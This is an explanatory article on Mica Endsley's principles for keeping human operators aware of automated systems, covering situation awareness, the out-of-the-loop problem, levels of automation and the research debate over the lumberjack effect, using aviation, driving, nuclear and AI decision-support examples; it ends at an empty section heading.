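# Endsley's design principles for keeping operators aware of automated tasks

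## The problem the principles address and what they say

Situation awareness is a person's knowledge of what is happening around them and what is about to happen. Mica Endsley, an American engineer and former Chief Scientist of the US Air Force, gave the term its standard definition in 1988 and has spent much of her career since studying how machines improve or impair it. Her design principles for automation concern jobs in which a machine does part of the work while a person, the operator, stays responsible for the outcome. Airline pilots have long had such jobs, and drivers of partly automated cars and people who supervise AI systems now have them too. Broadly, Endsley advises designers to automate routine tasks before tasks that require thinking, to keep the operator making decisions, and to make the machine's settings and actions easy to notice.

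### Three levels of awareness

In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, a February 2000 lecture to the Royal Aeronautical Society, Endsley divided situation awareness into three levels. Suppose a driver on a motorway sees brake lights come on three cars ahead and a van in the next lane with its indicator flashing. Perceiving these things is level 1. At level 2, she understands that the traffic is slowing and that the van's driver wants the gap in front of her. At level 3, she projects that in a few seconds the van will pull in just as the car ahead brakes, leaving her too little room to stop.

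A driver can lose situation awareness in three ways. She may miss a van's indicator, see it without understanding what the van's driver intends, or understand that and misjudge how much time she has. Designers need to distinguish these failures because the remedies differ. A brighter warning light helps someone who has missed a signal but does little for someone who has seen it and cannot tell what will happen next.

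Endsley used accident reviews to argue that situation awareness matters. Hartel, Smith and Prince (1991) reviewed 175 military aviation mishaps and found that problems of situation awareness were the leading causal factor. In her own review of major airline accidents between 1989 and 1992, Endsley found that such problems were a major factor in 88% of the accidents involving human error. Reviewers arrive at such figures already knowing what the crew missed, and the figures cover flying in general, with or without automation.

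### Why people fall out of the loop

People who have been watching automation do a task detect faults more slowly than people doing it themselves, and they take over less well afterwards. This is called the out-of-the-loop problem, and it was a concern before Endsley's work. Gawron (2019), in *Automation in Aviation*, reprints seven questions that the ergonomist Elwyn Edwards put to designers of airliner automation in 1977. Two of them were whether control suffers when an equipment failure brings the pilot "suddenly and unexpectedly into the control loop", and what happens to manual skill when pilots only occasionally fly by hand.

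Endsley gives three causes of the loss of awareness. All of them can affect the driver in the example once she switches on adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a distance from the car ahead.

An operator may stop watching an automated system that rarely fails, because watching it is dull and its reliability gives her a reason to attend to something else. Endsley (2018), in *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction*, distinguishes involuntary lapses from deliberate ones. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, cites a survey of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues in which 45% reported more complacency with the car's Autopilot and 21% reported relying on it too much. Yet 46% believed that Autopilot improved their situation awareness. They may have been partly right, since a driver with less to do can look around more. But people judge their own awareness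 badly, because Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between subjective and objective measures of it.

The driver also receives different information. With her own foot on the pedal, she can feel the car labouring uphill or notice that she is braking more often than usual, whereas cruise control makes these corrections silently. In cockpits, too, automation can hide physical limits, such as the time an engine needs to build up thrust (Vakil and Hansman, 2000, summarised by Gawron). Billings's 1991 NASA report, *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation*, lists accidents in which an automatic device was working at its limits and either it gave no warning or the crew failed to notice. One of them involved a China Airlines 747 off San Francisco.

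The remaining cause, passive processing, can affect even a driver who watches the road and has every instrument she needs. When she chooses a following distance herself, she has to compare speeds and judge gaps, and her understanding of the traffic and projection of what it will do come largely from that work. When the automation chooses the distance, she only needs to see the cars to monitor it, which is level 1 of situation awareness.

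The accident at Cali, Colombia, in December 1995, which Endsley analysed in her lecture, shows how the causes combine. The crew of a Boeing 757 had accepted a late change of runway and meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo. Their map marked Rozo with the letter R, so they entered R into the flight management computer, which steers the aircraft along a programmed route. In the computer's database R stood for Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, and the aircraft banked left, away from Cali. The pilots were busy with other tasks and took over a minute to notice. They then spent several minutes working out what had happened, which is what Endsley means by a loss of level 2 awareness. They turned back towards their course, but the aircraft was still descending, and no display related its height to the terrain. Endsley found no sign that the pilots, who knew their altitude, also knew how close the ground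 was until the proximity warning sounded. One accident cannot show how much poor monitoring, missing feedback and passive watching each contributed, and the inconsistent naming of the beacon was a design fault in its own right.

Loss of manual skill, Edwards's other concern, also makes takeovers worse. Endsley treats it separately from loss of awareness.

### The automation conundrum

Operators tend to pay less attention to automation as it improves. A driver whose cruise control misjudges a gap every ten minutes stays alert and often practises intervening. If it errs once a year, she has little reason to watch and gets no practice. Endsley (2017), in *From Here to Autonomy*, called this the automation conundrum: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over.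 Endsley later explained that "more automation" can mean automating more functions, for longer periods, at higher levels (a larger share of each task), or over longer sequences of tasks.

Better automation can reduce the number of accidents and still leave people less able to deal with the failures that remain. Billings reported that accident rates in US air transport had stayed level or fallen over ten years in which highly automated two-pilot aircraft were in service. Automatic ground-proximity warnings had sharply cut the number of crashes into terrain. He was writing because a new class of accident had also appeared, caused by problems in the interaction between crews and their automation. Endsley cites a count of only 26 such accidents among major air carriers between 1972 and 2013. The psychologist Christopher Wickens called this trade-off the "lumberjack effect", in which automation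 improves routine performance but makes the outcome worse when it fails.

The conundrum therefore matters most where the design relies on a person to step in. Endsley made this point about cars in 2018. Google's Waymo test vehicles drove 5,596 miles per disengagement (a return of control to the human driver) in 2017, while human drivers in the United States drove about 490,000 miles per crash. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since many disengagements would not have ended in a crash, and the Waymo figure applies only to the 2017 cars. Her argument depends only on the general condition that someone has to stay ready to intervene until a vehicle is safer alone than with a human driver.

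### The principles

Endsley and Jones, in the second edition of *Designing for Situation Awareness* (2012), offer fifty design principles on matters that range from alarms to teamwork. Eleven of them deal with automation. In paraphrase they are:

1. Automate only if necessary: each automated function risks taking the operator out of the loop, so a designer needs a better reason than that the technology exists.
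2. Automate routine actions before higher-level thinking: a machine that carries out the operator's choices leaves the understanding with the operator.
3. Support awareness in preference to supplying decisions: show people what the situation is and where it is heading, and let them draw the conclusion.
4. Keep the operator in control and in the loop: the person should have an active part in the task as well as the authority to overrule the machine.
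5. Avoid multiplying modes: every extra mode (a setting that determines how the automation behaves and what the operator's inputs do) is one more thing to learn and keep track of.
6. Make modes and system states salient: a change of setting should catch the eye of someone who is not looking for it.
7. Keep the automation consistent: the same command or display should mean the same thing in every mode and function.
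8. Avoid long queues of tasks set up in advance: an operator who has programmed a series of steps tends to drift away while the machine works through it.
9. Avoid cueing people to particular information: a highlight that marks what the machine considers important draws attention away from whatever it has missed.
10. Choose decision support that combines the strengths of person and machine: a system can, for instance, criticise the operator's plan or work out its consequences without proposing one of its own.
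11. Make the automation transparent: the operator should be able to see what it is doing, why, and what it will do next.

The principles address the three causes unevenly. Several restore lost feedback (salient modes, consistency, transparency), and several counter passive processing by leaving decisions with people. None makes a bored person attentive, so the principles mostly reduce lapses of monitoring indirectly, by giving people less to monitor and more to do.

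The first principle is the hardest to apply because there is no agreed test for what is "necessary". Edwards, quoted by Gawron, complained in 1976 of "a tendency to implement automated sub-systems where implementation is possible irrespective of desirability", and listed commercial competition among the same problems. For an airline that wants two pilots in the cockpit instead of three, a good deal of automation is necessary.

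### From cockpit guidelines to AI

Charles Billings, at NASA's Ames Research Center, wrote the most direct forerunner of Endsley's list. The US airlines' trade association had put automation first in its national plan for human factors, complaining that nobody had a scientifically based philosophy for dividing tasks between the machine and the pilot. Billings answered in 1991 with guidelines for what he called human-centred automation, in separate sets for automation that controls the aircraft, presents information and manages the flight. Among other things, he wanted automation to be predictable, comprehensible, simple, informative and subordinate to the pilot. *Automation*, a chapter of design rules from the US Federal Aviation Administration, draws on Billings for its rule that automated systems must never remove the user from command. The chapter also has a rule similar to Endsley's first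 principle, that designers may automate a function only if doing so improves performance without reducing human involvement.

Billings argued that pilots must command the flight because they are responsible for it. Endsley added a theory of what the person needs to know. In 1995 she set out the full three-level theory in one paper and, in another with Esin Kiris, linked the out-of-the-loop problem to poor displays, poor monitoring and lost engagement. In 1996 she extended the account to distrust, since people also monitor badly when a system raises too many false alarms. Her recommendations in 2000 were still specific to the cockpit. She called for one integrated display of the lateral and vertical flight path, much simpler reprogramming in critical phases of flight, and training in when to drop to a lower level of automation.

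The general list of principles appears in the textbook *Designing for Situation Awareness*. The first edition, by Endsley, Bolte and Jones (2003), addressed designers in medicine, nuclear power and ground transport as well as aviation. The second, by Endsley and Jones, used examples from more fields, expanded the discussion of the principles and added chapters on training and unmanned vehicles.

By 2017 Endsley was writing about autonomous systems, and the conundrum had become the central idea. Parts of the older list carried over into the new guidelines. A 2016 press summary, *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator*, mentions using autonomy only where necessary, keeping it consistent, and improving the user's awareness. The following year Endsley presented the automation principles as a checklist for evaluating a Tesla.

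The 2017 paper also contains the human-autonomy system oversight model, which links the causes to the designer's choices. In the model, successful oversight and intervention depend on the operator's situation awareness. The interface affects awareness directly, through clear information, salient modes and limits, support at handovers, and displays that make the automation understandable and predictable. Awareness also depends on attention, which is affected by trust and competing tasks, and on engagement, which is affected by how the design divides the work. The designer chooses how much to automate, whether the division shifts during operation, and how detailed the operator's commands are, from steering by hand to naming a goal and leaving the steps to the machine. Operators trust a more reliable system more and so give it less attention. The model gives the direction of these influences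 but not their size, so a designer cannot use it to calculate how much a particular function will reduce awareness.

Machine learning raised two problems that the cockpit guidelines did not address. Endsley observed in 2023 that even the developers of such systems often cannot say which features of a situation drive the output, and that a system that keeps learning can change until it no longer matches its users' understanding of it. Her requirements for AI therefore go beyond the earlier list. Besides transparency during the task, they include labels on anything a machine has produced, explanations of what the system can and cannot do, disclosure of its biases, refresher training as it changes, and renewed testing with human users before each deployment. The system should also detect when it cannot handle a situation and request help.

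The 2023 argument opens with a claim that has dated, that AI "is still not that intelligent". Endsley was describing the chatbots of that spring, which she thought could only rephrase stored information and predict likely words. The conundrum does not depend on that claim. If the conundrum is right, more capable systems will be harder to oversee for as long as a person has to catch their mistakes.

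## Deciding what to automate and whether to inform or advise

A designer can apply Endsley's first three principles by asking three questions about a task, in order. Does a machine need to do it? If so, can the machine do the routine actions and leave the judgement to the operator? If the operator also needs help with the judgement, should the machine supply information or advice?

### Whether a task needs automating

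According to the FAA chapter, designers should decide what to automate by starting from the explicit goals of the system, rather than by asking, as they often do, whether a machine would do the task better than a person. For example, a machine may hold a ship's course more precisely than a helmsman but leave nobody on the bridge who has noticed the current.

Automation is most justified for tasks that people cannot do at all. No driver can release and reapply the brakes quickly enough to hold the car at the edge of a skid, so antilock brakes do it. Even so, Lee and Seppelt write in *Human Factors in Automation Design* that antilock brakes have not delivered the safety gains people hoped for, partly because drivers change how they drive once they have them.

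Saving labour is another common reason to automate. Lee and Seppelt report that cargo ships and oil tankers can sail with 8 to 12 crew members, compared with 30 to 40 about forty years earlier. But owners tend to choose a crew size that suits the open ocean, where automation handles most tasks, and the same few people then have to bring the ship into port.

Automation often saves work when operators have little to do and adds work when they are busy. For example, a flight management computer makes level flight easier but adds programming during the approach, when pilots are also talking to controllers and preparing to land. Lee and Seppelt use the established term "clumsy automation" for this. In her 2000 lecture, Endsley cited findings that pilots reported the same or higher workload with automation in critical phases of flight, that turning automation on during a busy period added to the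 load, and that people rated monitoring itself as hard work. A designer who wants to reduce workload therefore needs to know when the busy periods occur and whether the automation would help during them.

Like the automation conundrum, the principle matters less when nobody needs to step in. If a thermostat fails, the people in the room get cold and someone adjusts it, so their earlier lack of awareness does little harm.

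### Routine actions before judgement

If a task does need automating, Endsley divides it into monitoring and integrating information, generating options, deciding between them, and carrying out the decision. Her second principle is that designers should start by automating the carrying out of decisions.

Her lecture summarised experiments that support this order. While the automation worked normally, people performed better when it carried out their decisions and worse when it helped them generate strategies. But after a failure, people recovered most slowly if the system had let them queue tasks well in advance, so a machine that only carries out orders can still take its operator out of the loop if she gives them long before they take effect.

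Outsiders can also find it hard to tell which actions are routine. Lee and Seppelt point out that when mariners plot a ship's position on a paper chart, which looks like clerical work, they also check one another's plots, share their doubts about them and train junior colleagues. An electronic chart does the plotting, so mariners lose that occasion to check, discuss and teach. Similarly, when paper mills moved operators from the plant floor to control rooms, the operators could no longer hear, smell or feel the machinery. Before automating a routine action, a designer should find out what people learn from doing it.

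### What happened when an expert system made the decisions

The main experimental evidence for keeping judgement with people comes from *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995), in which Endsley and Kiris automated a car navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules to reach a recommendation, helped participants to make navigation decisions. The experiment compared five arrangements:

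- The participant decided without help.
- The system recommended an option and the participant decided.
- The system chose and acted only if the participant consented.
- The system chose and acted unless the participant vetoed it.
- The system decided and acted alone.

The researchers measured participants' awareness with questions that separated what they had perceived of the situation from what they had understood. Then the expert system failed and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

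Participants perceived the information about equally well in every arrangement, but they understood it less well with the expert system than without it, and least well when the system had full control. After the failure, people who had been out of the loop also took longer to decide, though the delay was smaller if they had kept more control beforehand.

Endsley and Kiris concluded that the shift from active to passive processing was the most likely cause. The results fit that explanation better than the main alternative, that people had stopped looking at the screen, which should also have lowered their scores on the questions about perception. The conclusion is still an inference, because the experiment did not measure processing directly. A laboratory navigation task also lacks the danger that might keep a real operator thinking. Still, the result suggests that a good display may not be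 enough, because these participants had seen the information but had not worked out what it meant.

### Judging the situation and the advice

Automated recommendations create the decision-support dilemma, even though they seem to be a safe compromise because the operator makes the final decision. She still has to work out what is happening, and now she also has to judge whether the machine's advice fits the situation. Doing both properly adds to her work, but if she skips the first, she has no basis for judging the advice.

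The benefit of an expert system's advice depends heavily on how the pilot handles it. Suppose the pilot and the system each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in 81% of cases and both wrong in 1%, and they will disagree in the other 18%. If the pilot can always tell which answer is right when they disagree, the two together reach 99% accuracy. If she picks at random, they reach 90%, the same as either alone, so the advice helps only if she chooses correctly in more than half of the disagreements.

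She also has to form her own view first, and people tend not to. HFES's *Artificial Intelligence Guardrails for Human Use*, a policy statement from the professional society for human factors, warns that people anchor on an AI system's recommendation and then gather information to agree or disagree with it. This reduces the number of disagreements that might have exposed an error. The wording and format of the advice also affect how much it influences them. HFES concludes that designers cannot count on users to compensate for an AI system's biases.

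### Status displays and command displays

A machine can present information that bears on a decision as a description of the situation (a status display) or as an instruction (a command display). Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two for in-flight icing in *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (2001). Ice on the wings and ice on the tailplane can both make an aircraft stall, but the recoveries are close to opposite, so a pilot who misdiagnoses the icing and applies the wrong one makes things worse.

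Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed what to do about it. Across the approaches, the researchers varied whether the aid was accurate, whether the pilot was familiar with that kind of icing, when the icing began, and whether the autopilot was on.

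Accurate information from either display helped the pilots handle the icing. Inaccurate information made them do worse than pilots with no aid, and the harm was greater with the command display and in unfamiliar conditions. Sarter and Schroeder recommended status displays for high-risk work unless designers can assume the aid is perfectly reliable.

That condition is stricter than necessary. A command display could be better on average if its errors were rare enough and its correct advice saved enough time. The finding about unfamiliar icing is a stronger objection to command displays, because pilots most need help in those conditions and are least able to recognise bad advice. With nine pilots in each group, the experiment shows the direction of these effects more reliably than their size.

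A description that looks accurate can mislead operators even if it does not tell them what to do. The cruise ship Royal Majesty had an electronic chart that combined satellite and other navigation data into one position. When the satellite signal was lost, the system switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading. The chart continued to show the ship on its intended course while the ship drifted miles away from it. The crew followed the chart for more than 24 hours, despite lights on the shore and a change in the colour of the water, until the ship ran aground. The chart presented an estimate as fact, with no indication of how good the underlying data were, so it gave the crew as little reason to check their position as a command would have.

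### Cues that direct attention

Highlighting falls between information and advice. A box drawn around a target on a screen shows the operator where to look but not what to do. In *Target Cuing in Visual Search*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999) asked military personnel to find objects hidden in images of terrain while also monitoring a display close to the eye. The display cued the location of some of the objects. The scenes occasionally also contained a nuclear device, which was not cued and was the most important object to find.

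Cues helped participants find the objects they expected but made them more likely to miss unexpected ones. The increase in misses was smaller when the symbols were aligned with the scene than when they stayed fixed on the screen. In a second experiment, using a hand-held display instead of a head-worn one reduced it further. Better display design can therefore limit the problem, although it did not remove it.

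These results support Endsley and Jones's advice against cueing and show that even a correct cue can lead someone to miss something else. There is still a strong case for cues when the machine finds nearly everything that matters and a person would take too long to search unaided. A designer can also limit the harm by letting the operator turn the highlights off, or by showing them only after the operator has searched once without them.

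### AI systems that offer evidence

Researchers have begun to test similar alternatives with machine learning. *Towards the New XAI* (Thao Le, Tim Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared a system that recommended an answer with one that listed evidence for and against each possible answer and left the choice to the user. People given the evidence made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but they were also slightly more likely to ignore it when it was right.

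Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, tested another alternative on investment decisions. Participants used one AI system that recommended investments and another that responded to the reasons they had written down for their own choice. The second fitted better into their thinking and led to slightly better outcomes. The recommendations took less effort to use and gave people more ideas that they had not considered, so someone making dozens of such decisions a day might reasonably prefer them.

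### When withholding advice costs performance

The arguments so far depend on the person being able to contribute something to the decision. Suppose the expert system in the earlier example is right 99% of the time while the pilot stays at 90%. They disagree in about 11% of cases, and the system is right in eleven out of every twelve of those. The pilot is right 99% of the time if she always follows the system, about 94.5% if she tosses a coin over each disagreement, and 90% if she decides alone. Her involvement makes the result worse unless she is very good at spotting the system's rare errors.

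*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found a similar pattern in experiments. Across 106 studies, people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Combining them improved results when people were more accurate than the AI and worsened results when the AI was more accurate. So when a machine makes a decision much better than the operator does, supporting her understanding may preserve her awareness but lead to more errors. A machine that is better on average can still perform poorly in rare situations, and a designer needs to know how it does in those before relying on it.

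Time pressure can justify a command as well. When two airliners are on course to collide, their collision-avoidance equipment orders one crew to climb and the other to descend. The pilots have seconds to respond, and they cannot work out from a traffic display which way the other crew will go. In July 2002, over Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Tupolev to descend while their equipment was ordering them to climb. They obeyed the controller and collided with a Boeing 757 freighter that was descending as its own equipment had ordered. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The FAA chapter includes a related exception, that automation should not be able to veto what users do unless they have too little time to make a decision.

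A command display suits a decision that comes suddenly, has few possible answers and arises in conditions where the machine has proved reliable. Most decisions in a cockpit or control room allow more time, and many depend on facts the machine doesn't have.

### Turning an advisory display into one that supports understanding

Lee and Seppelt describe a flight-planning system that could lead pilots to make very poor decisions because it treated weather forecasts as certain. A simplified, invented example shows how a designer might correct this kind of fault.

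An aircraft reaches its destination during a thunderstorm. It has fuel for 70 minutes of flight, but the crew must keep 30 minutes of that in reserve. The nearest alternative airport is 25 minutes away. The storm is forecast to clear in 10 minutes, and the advisory display reads "Hold 10 minutes, then land." The crew can accept or reject this advice, but they cannot see what it depends on.

To redesign the display, the designer first asks what the pilots need to know to decide whether to wait or divert. At level 1 of situation awareness, they need to know the fuel, the weather and the distance to the alternative. At level 2, they need to know how long they can wait. The machine can calculate this by subtracting the reserve and the flight to the alternative from the fuel on board, which leaves 15 minutes (70 − 30 − 25). At level 3, they need to know whether the storm is likely to clear within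 that time. Suppose the weather service's best estimate is 10 minutes, with a range of 5 to 25. The new display shows the estimate on a timeline, with the range as a band and a line at 15 minutes, when the pilots lose the option of diverting.

The pilots can now see that a storm at the slow end of the forecast would outlast their fuel margin. They may decide to wait 10 minutes and look again, or to leave at once because the alternative airport is filling up. The machine has still done a good deal of work for them by integrating the information and matching it to their goals. *On the road to autonomy, remember the operator* lists this kind of help among Endsley's guidelines.

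Based on the other findings, the display should show the forecast's age and source, so that the crew don't mistake an estimate for a fact, as the Royal Majesty's crew did. It should give the alternative airports equal prominence instead of highlighting the software's top-ranked one. A command becomes easier to justify as the 15 minutes run out. The designer might add a "Divert now" alert at that point, since there is little left to weigh up and a delay would use the reserve.

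The new display takes longer to read than a single line of advice, and a tired crew may not study it. The designer should therefore compare the two versions in a simulator, including some approaches where the forecast is wrong.

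## Choosing how much to automate

After deciding that a machine should help with a task, a designer must choose how much of the task it should do. Software for the crew waiting out a thunderstorm could calculate how long they can hold, recommend holding, or fly the holding pattern itself unless they object. Researchers have arranged such choices on scales and measured how people perform at different points on them. Most laboratory results suggest that more automation improves performance in routine operation but worsens it after a failure. Two researchers who study nuclear control rooms doubt that this holds for experts doing realistic work.

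### Ten levels from four functions

Early scales of automation mainly described who makes a decision. Endsley and Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, covered the whole task, using Endsley's division into four functions, from monitoring to implementing. The person, the machine or both together can perform each function, which allows 81 combinations. Endsley and Kaber numbered ten of these as levels of automation.

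| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| 2. Action support | Both | Person | Person | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Person | Person | Machine |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Person | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Person | Machine |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Machine |
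| 7. Rigid system | Both | Machine | Person | Machine |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Machine | Machine |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Machine | Machine | Machine |
| 10. Full automation | Machine | Machine | Machine | Machine |

A higher level does not always give the machine a larger share of every function. From level 6 to level 7 (a rigid system), for instance, the machine takes over generating the options, but the operator, who shared the selection with the machine at level 6, now chooses from its list alone. A designer therefore learns more from a level's row in the table than from its number.

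In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) recounts the origins of a different scheme, which he published with Raja Parasuraman and Thomas Sheridan in 2000. The scheme classifies automation by stage and level. The stage is the kind of work the machine does: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action or carrying it out. The level is how much of that work it does. In a hospital, software can draw attention to abnormal symptoms, combine them into a diagnosis, recommend a treatment, or run the pump that delivers the drug. The level can differ from stage to stage, so a machine may make the whole diagnosis while a doctor chooses the treatment unaided.

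This scheme separates gathering information from interpreting it, which Endsley and Kaber combine under monitoring, so it is more useful for deciding whether to give operators information or advice. For example, the redesign of the "Hold 10 minutes" display moved the automation back a stage, from choosing an action to interpreting information. Endsley and Kaber's scale describes the decision in more detail, because it separates thinking of options from choosing among them.

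### Routine performance and recovery in one experiment

Endsley and Kaber tested their levels of automation on thirty people. The participants watched targets move across a radar-like display and had to clear them before they collided or reached the centre. The automation failed several times during the trials, and the participants had to do the task by hand.

While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the machine carry out their choices. But when it failed, those who had stopped performing the actions themselves recovered less well.

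Batch processing (level 3) means queuing tasks in advance, which Endsley linked to the slowest recovery in her 2000 lecture. A likely reason is that an operator planning her sixth target is no longer following what the machine is doing with the second, so she loses track of how much of her plan it has completed.

Performance was worse when the person and the machine both generated options than when either did it alone. They share this function at four of the ten levels of automation, including the one called decision support. People may have had less time to clear targets because they were comparing the machine's suggestions with their own. The result comes from a single fast-moving task, and a doctor with an hour to consider a diagnosis might well benefit from a second list of options.

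When the machine selected the option, participants reported less workload and had better situation awareness, though performance improved only slightly. In the earlier navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris, however, people understood least when the machine had full control. Endsley later explained such differences by what people do with the attention that automation frees. People with nothing else to do can look around more and may know more, but that advantage tends to disappear when other tasks compete for their attention. Participants in the 1999 experiment had no other task, whereas pilots and nurses nearly always do.

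*Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) provides some separate support for leaving the last action to a person. It compared manual control, partial automation and full automation of an aerial weapons task. Under partial automation, the computer located and identified the target and the pilot controlled weapon release. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full automation.

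### Pooling eighteen experiments

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that each compared at least two amounts of automation. The experiments covered many kinds of work, including air traffic control, process control and drone supervision, so the researchers needed a common measure of how much was automated.

They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises with both level and stage. Within an experiment, a system ranked higher if it did more of the work at a given stage, covered a later stage, or both. Manual work ranked zero. This ranking cannot compare a system that does a lot at an early stage with one that does a little at a later stage, such as software that makes a complete diagnosis and software that only suggests possible treatments. None of the 18 experiments included such a comparison, but designers often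 have to make one.

The researchers also ranked the conditions in each experiment by their results, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed by a statistically significant amount. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. A tau of 1 means each step up in the degree of automation came with a higher score, −1 means each step up came with a lower score, and 0 means no consistent pattern.

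| Measure | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.51 |
| Manual performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as rated by the operators | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, a higher degree of automation went with better routine performance, worse performance after a failure, somewhat lower workload and poorer awareness, a pattern called the lumberjack effect. The gain in routine performance was the most consistent result. The loss of awareness was much less consistent, as awareness fell in five experiments, was unaffected in four and improved in two. The workload result was of borderline statistical significance.

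Tau measures how consistently the conditions fall in order, not how far apart they are. A machine that slowed every takeover by half a second could produce the same tau as one that caused a crash at every takeover. The researchers used ranks because few of the original papers reported effect sizes.

The sharpest loss appeared when automation moved from interpreting information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the average tau rose to 0.68 for routine performance and fell to −0.90 for performance after a failure. The researchers proposed that choosing actions keeps people's knowledge of the situation current. They recommended that operators keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions wherever a failed takeover would be serious. This fits Endsley's advice to support awareness rather than supply decisions.

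The evidence for that boundary is weaker than a reader might assume from the −0.90 figure. Only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, with values of −0.82 and −1, and both came from Manzey and Onnasch's own group in Berlin. It is reasonable to think the boundary matters, and other work supports the idea, such as Sarter and Schroeder's results on icing displays, but the figure is not a measured property of automation in general.

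The pooled results also conflict with Endsley and Kiris's 1995 suggestion that a medium level of automation might give operators most of the benefit with few drawbacks. Onnasch and her colleagues found no degree of automation below which the routine benefits came without drawbacks. Endsley and Kaber's experiment does not fit either account well. Its tau for performance after a failure was only 0.03, probably because batch processing, one of its worst arrangements for recovery, is near the bottom of the scale.

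### Whether experts show the same pattern

Fourteen of the 18 experiments used students as participants, and only three used experts in the job. Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning thought this made the results a weak guide to complex workplaces. They had come to this view over years of research at the Halden Reactor Project, an international programme based in Norway. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they described "four studies on the road to disillusionment".

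In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the lumberjack effect with professional operators in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the control room and behaviour of a nuclear plant. Eight crews of three each used a computerised system that helped them work through operating procedures at four degrees of automation, starting from manual. In every scenario a pressure relief valve stuck open, and the crew had to close another valve to stop the loss of coolant. Later disturbances exposed the same fault again.

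The degree of automation did not significantly affect how quickly or how well the crews dealt with the valve. Situation awareness, as the researchers measured it, improved as automation increased. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), welcomed the realism of Jamieson and Skraaning's study but raised five objections to its conclusion. The strongest was that the study had not measured routine performance. Without that measure, it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. It could still test for the failure penalty, and it found none.

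The objection about situation awareness also stands. After each scenario, operators rated how important various process parameters were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. As Wickens and colleagues pointed out, an operator can know that the state of a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. By the end of a scenario, she may also have worked out what she failed to notice at the time. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that an earlier measure based on eye movements, which inspired theirs, agreed with a more established test of awareness, but this does not show that their own measure does.

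Wickens and his colleagues also objected that the valve had failed and not the automation, but this objection was weaker. Endsley agreed with them on most points in 2024, but she thought the fault was representative of many automation failures. If a stuck valve keeps a procedure system from continuing, the system has stopped helping the crew, even though the valve is at fault. The study did leave out a case that may be more dangerous, in which the system gives the crew a wrong instruction.

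Eight crews may also have been too few to reveal a difference. Jamieson and Skraaning addressed much of this objection in *The Harder They Fall* (2020), which added data from two more scenarios. They again found no significant effect on response time or task performance, and they kept their sceptical conclusion. They estimated that the larger analysis had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed (a statistical power of 0.94), though it could have missed a smaller one.

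Finally, Wickens and his colleagues objected that the study gave too little weight to the crews' reports of more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation. Experienced operators may well notice a risk before it affects their performance. But people judge their own awareness badly, so these ratings are better treated as a reason for further testing than as evidence that performance had suffered.

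The study is therefore evidence against a universal failure penalty, but it does not show that complex workplaces are free of the trade-off. Other realistic studies don't settle the question either. In one, twenty air traffic controllers did better with a conflict-detection aid while it worked. When it was unreliable, they tended to do worse than without it, but that difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.14). A drone study that Jamieson and Skraaning cited in support of their view had only six participants. In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe and colleagues studied a complex control task and found that perceived workload fell as the level of automation rose, even during disruption. Performance varied least between people at the highest level. A middle level still gave much of the benefit, and might cost less and be simpler to build.

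In 2024 the disagreement turned to what evidence would refute the lumberjack effect. Endsley argued that automation makes failures of oversight more likely but doesn't cause one every time, so a few studies that find no effect cannot refute it. She also cited aviation accidents, classing 58% of the 26 automation-related cases in Gawron's review as out-of-the-loop or awareness problems. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the model predicts a general effect of the degree of automation, and that its supporters should demonstrate this effect in representative workplaces.

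Endsley is right that one null result cannot refute a claim about probabilities. But the accidents show only that experts do lose awareness with automation. To show that they lose more awareness as automation increases, one would also need to know how many flights at each degree of automation ended safely.

Researchers on both sides agreed that experiments use too narrow a range of failures. In experiments, the automation usually stops working suddenly and at random, whereas in real work its failures often depend on conditions that an experienced operator learns to recognise. Laboratory studies may therefore exaggerate the failure penalty. They may also understate it, because participants typically meet several failures in one session and become better at catching them after the first, while a pilot may go years without seeing one.

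The question was still open in 2026, and research on cars has not produced a simple answer. Vasta and Biondi (2025) began their meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, because earlier studies disagreed about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload and how much it draws their eyes from the road. A designer can reasonably start by assuming a failure penalty, but needs to measure it in the system at hand.

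### Whether levels help designers

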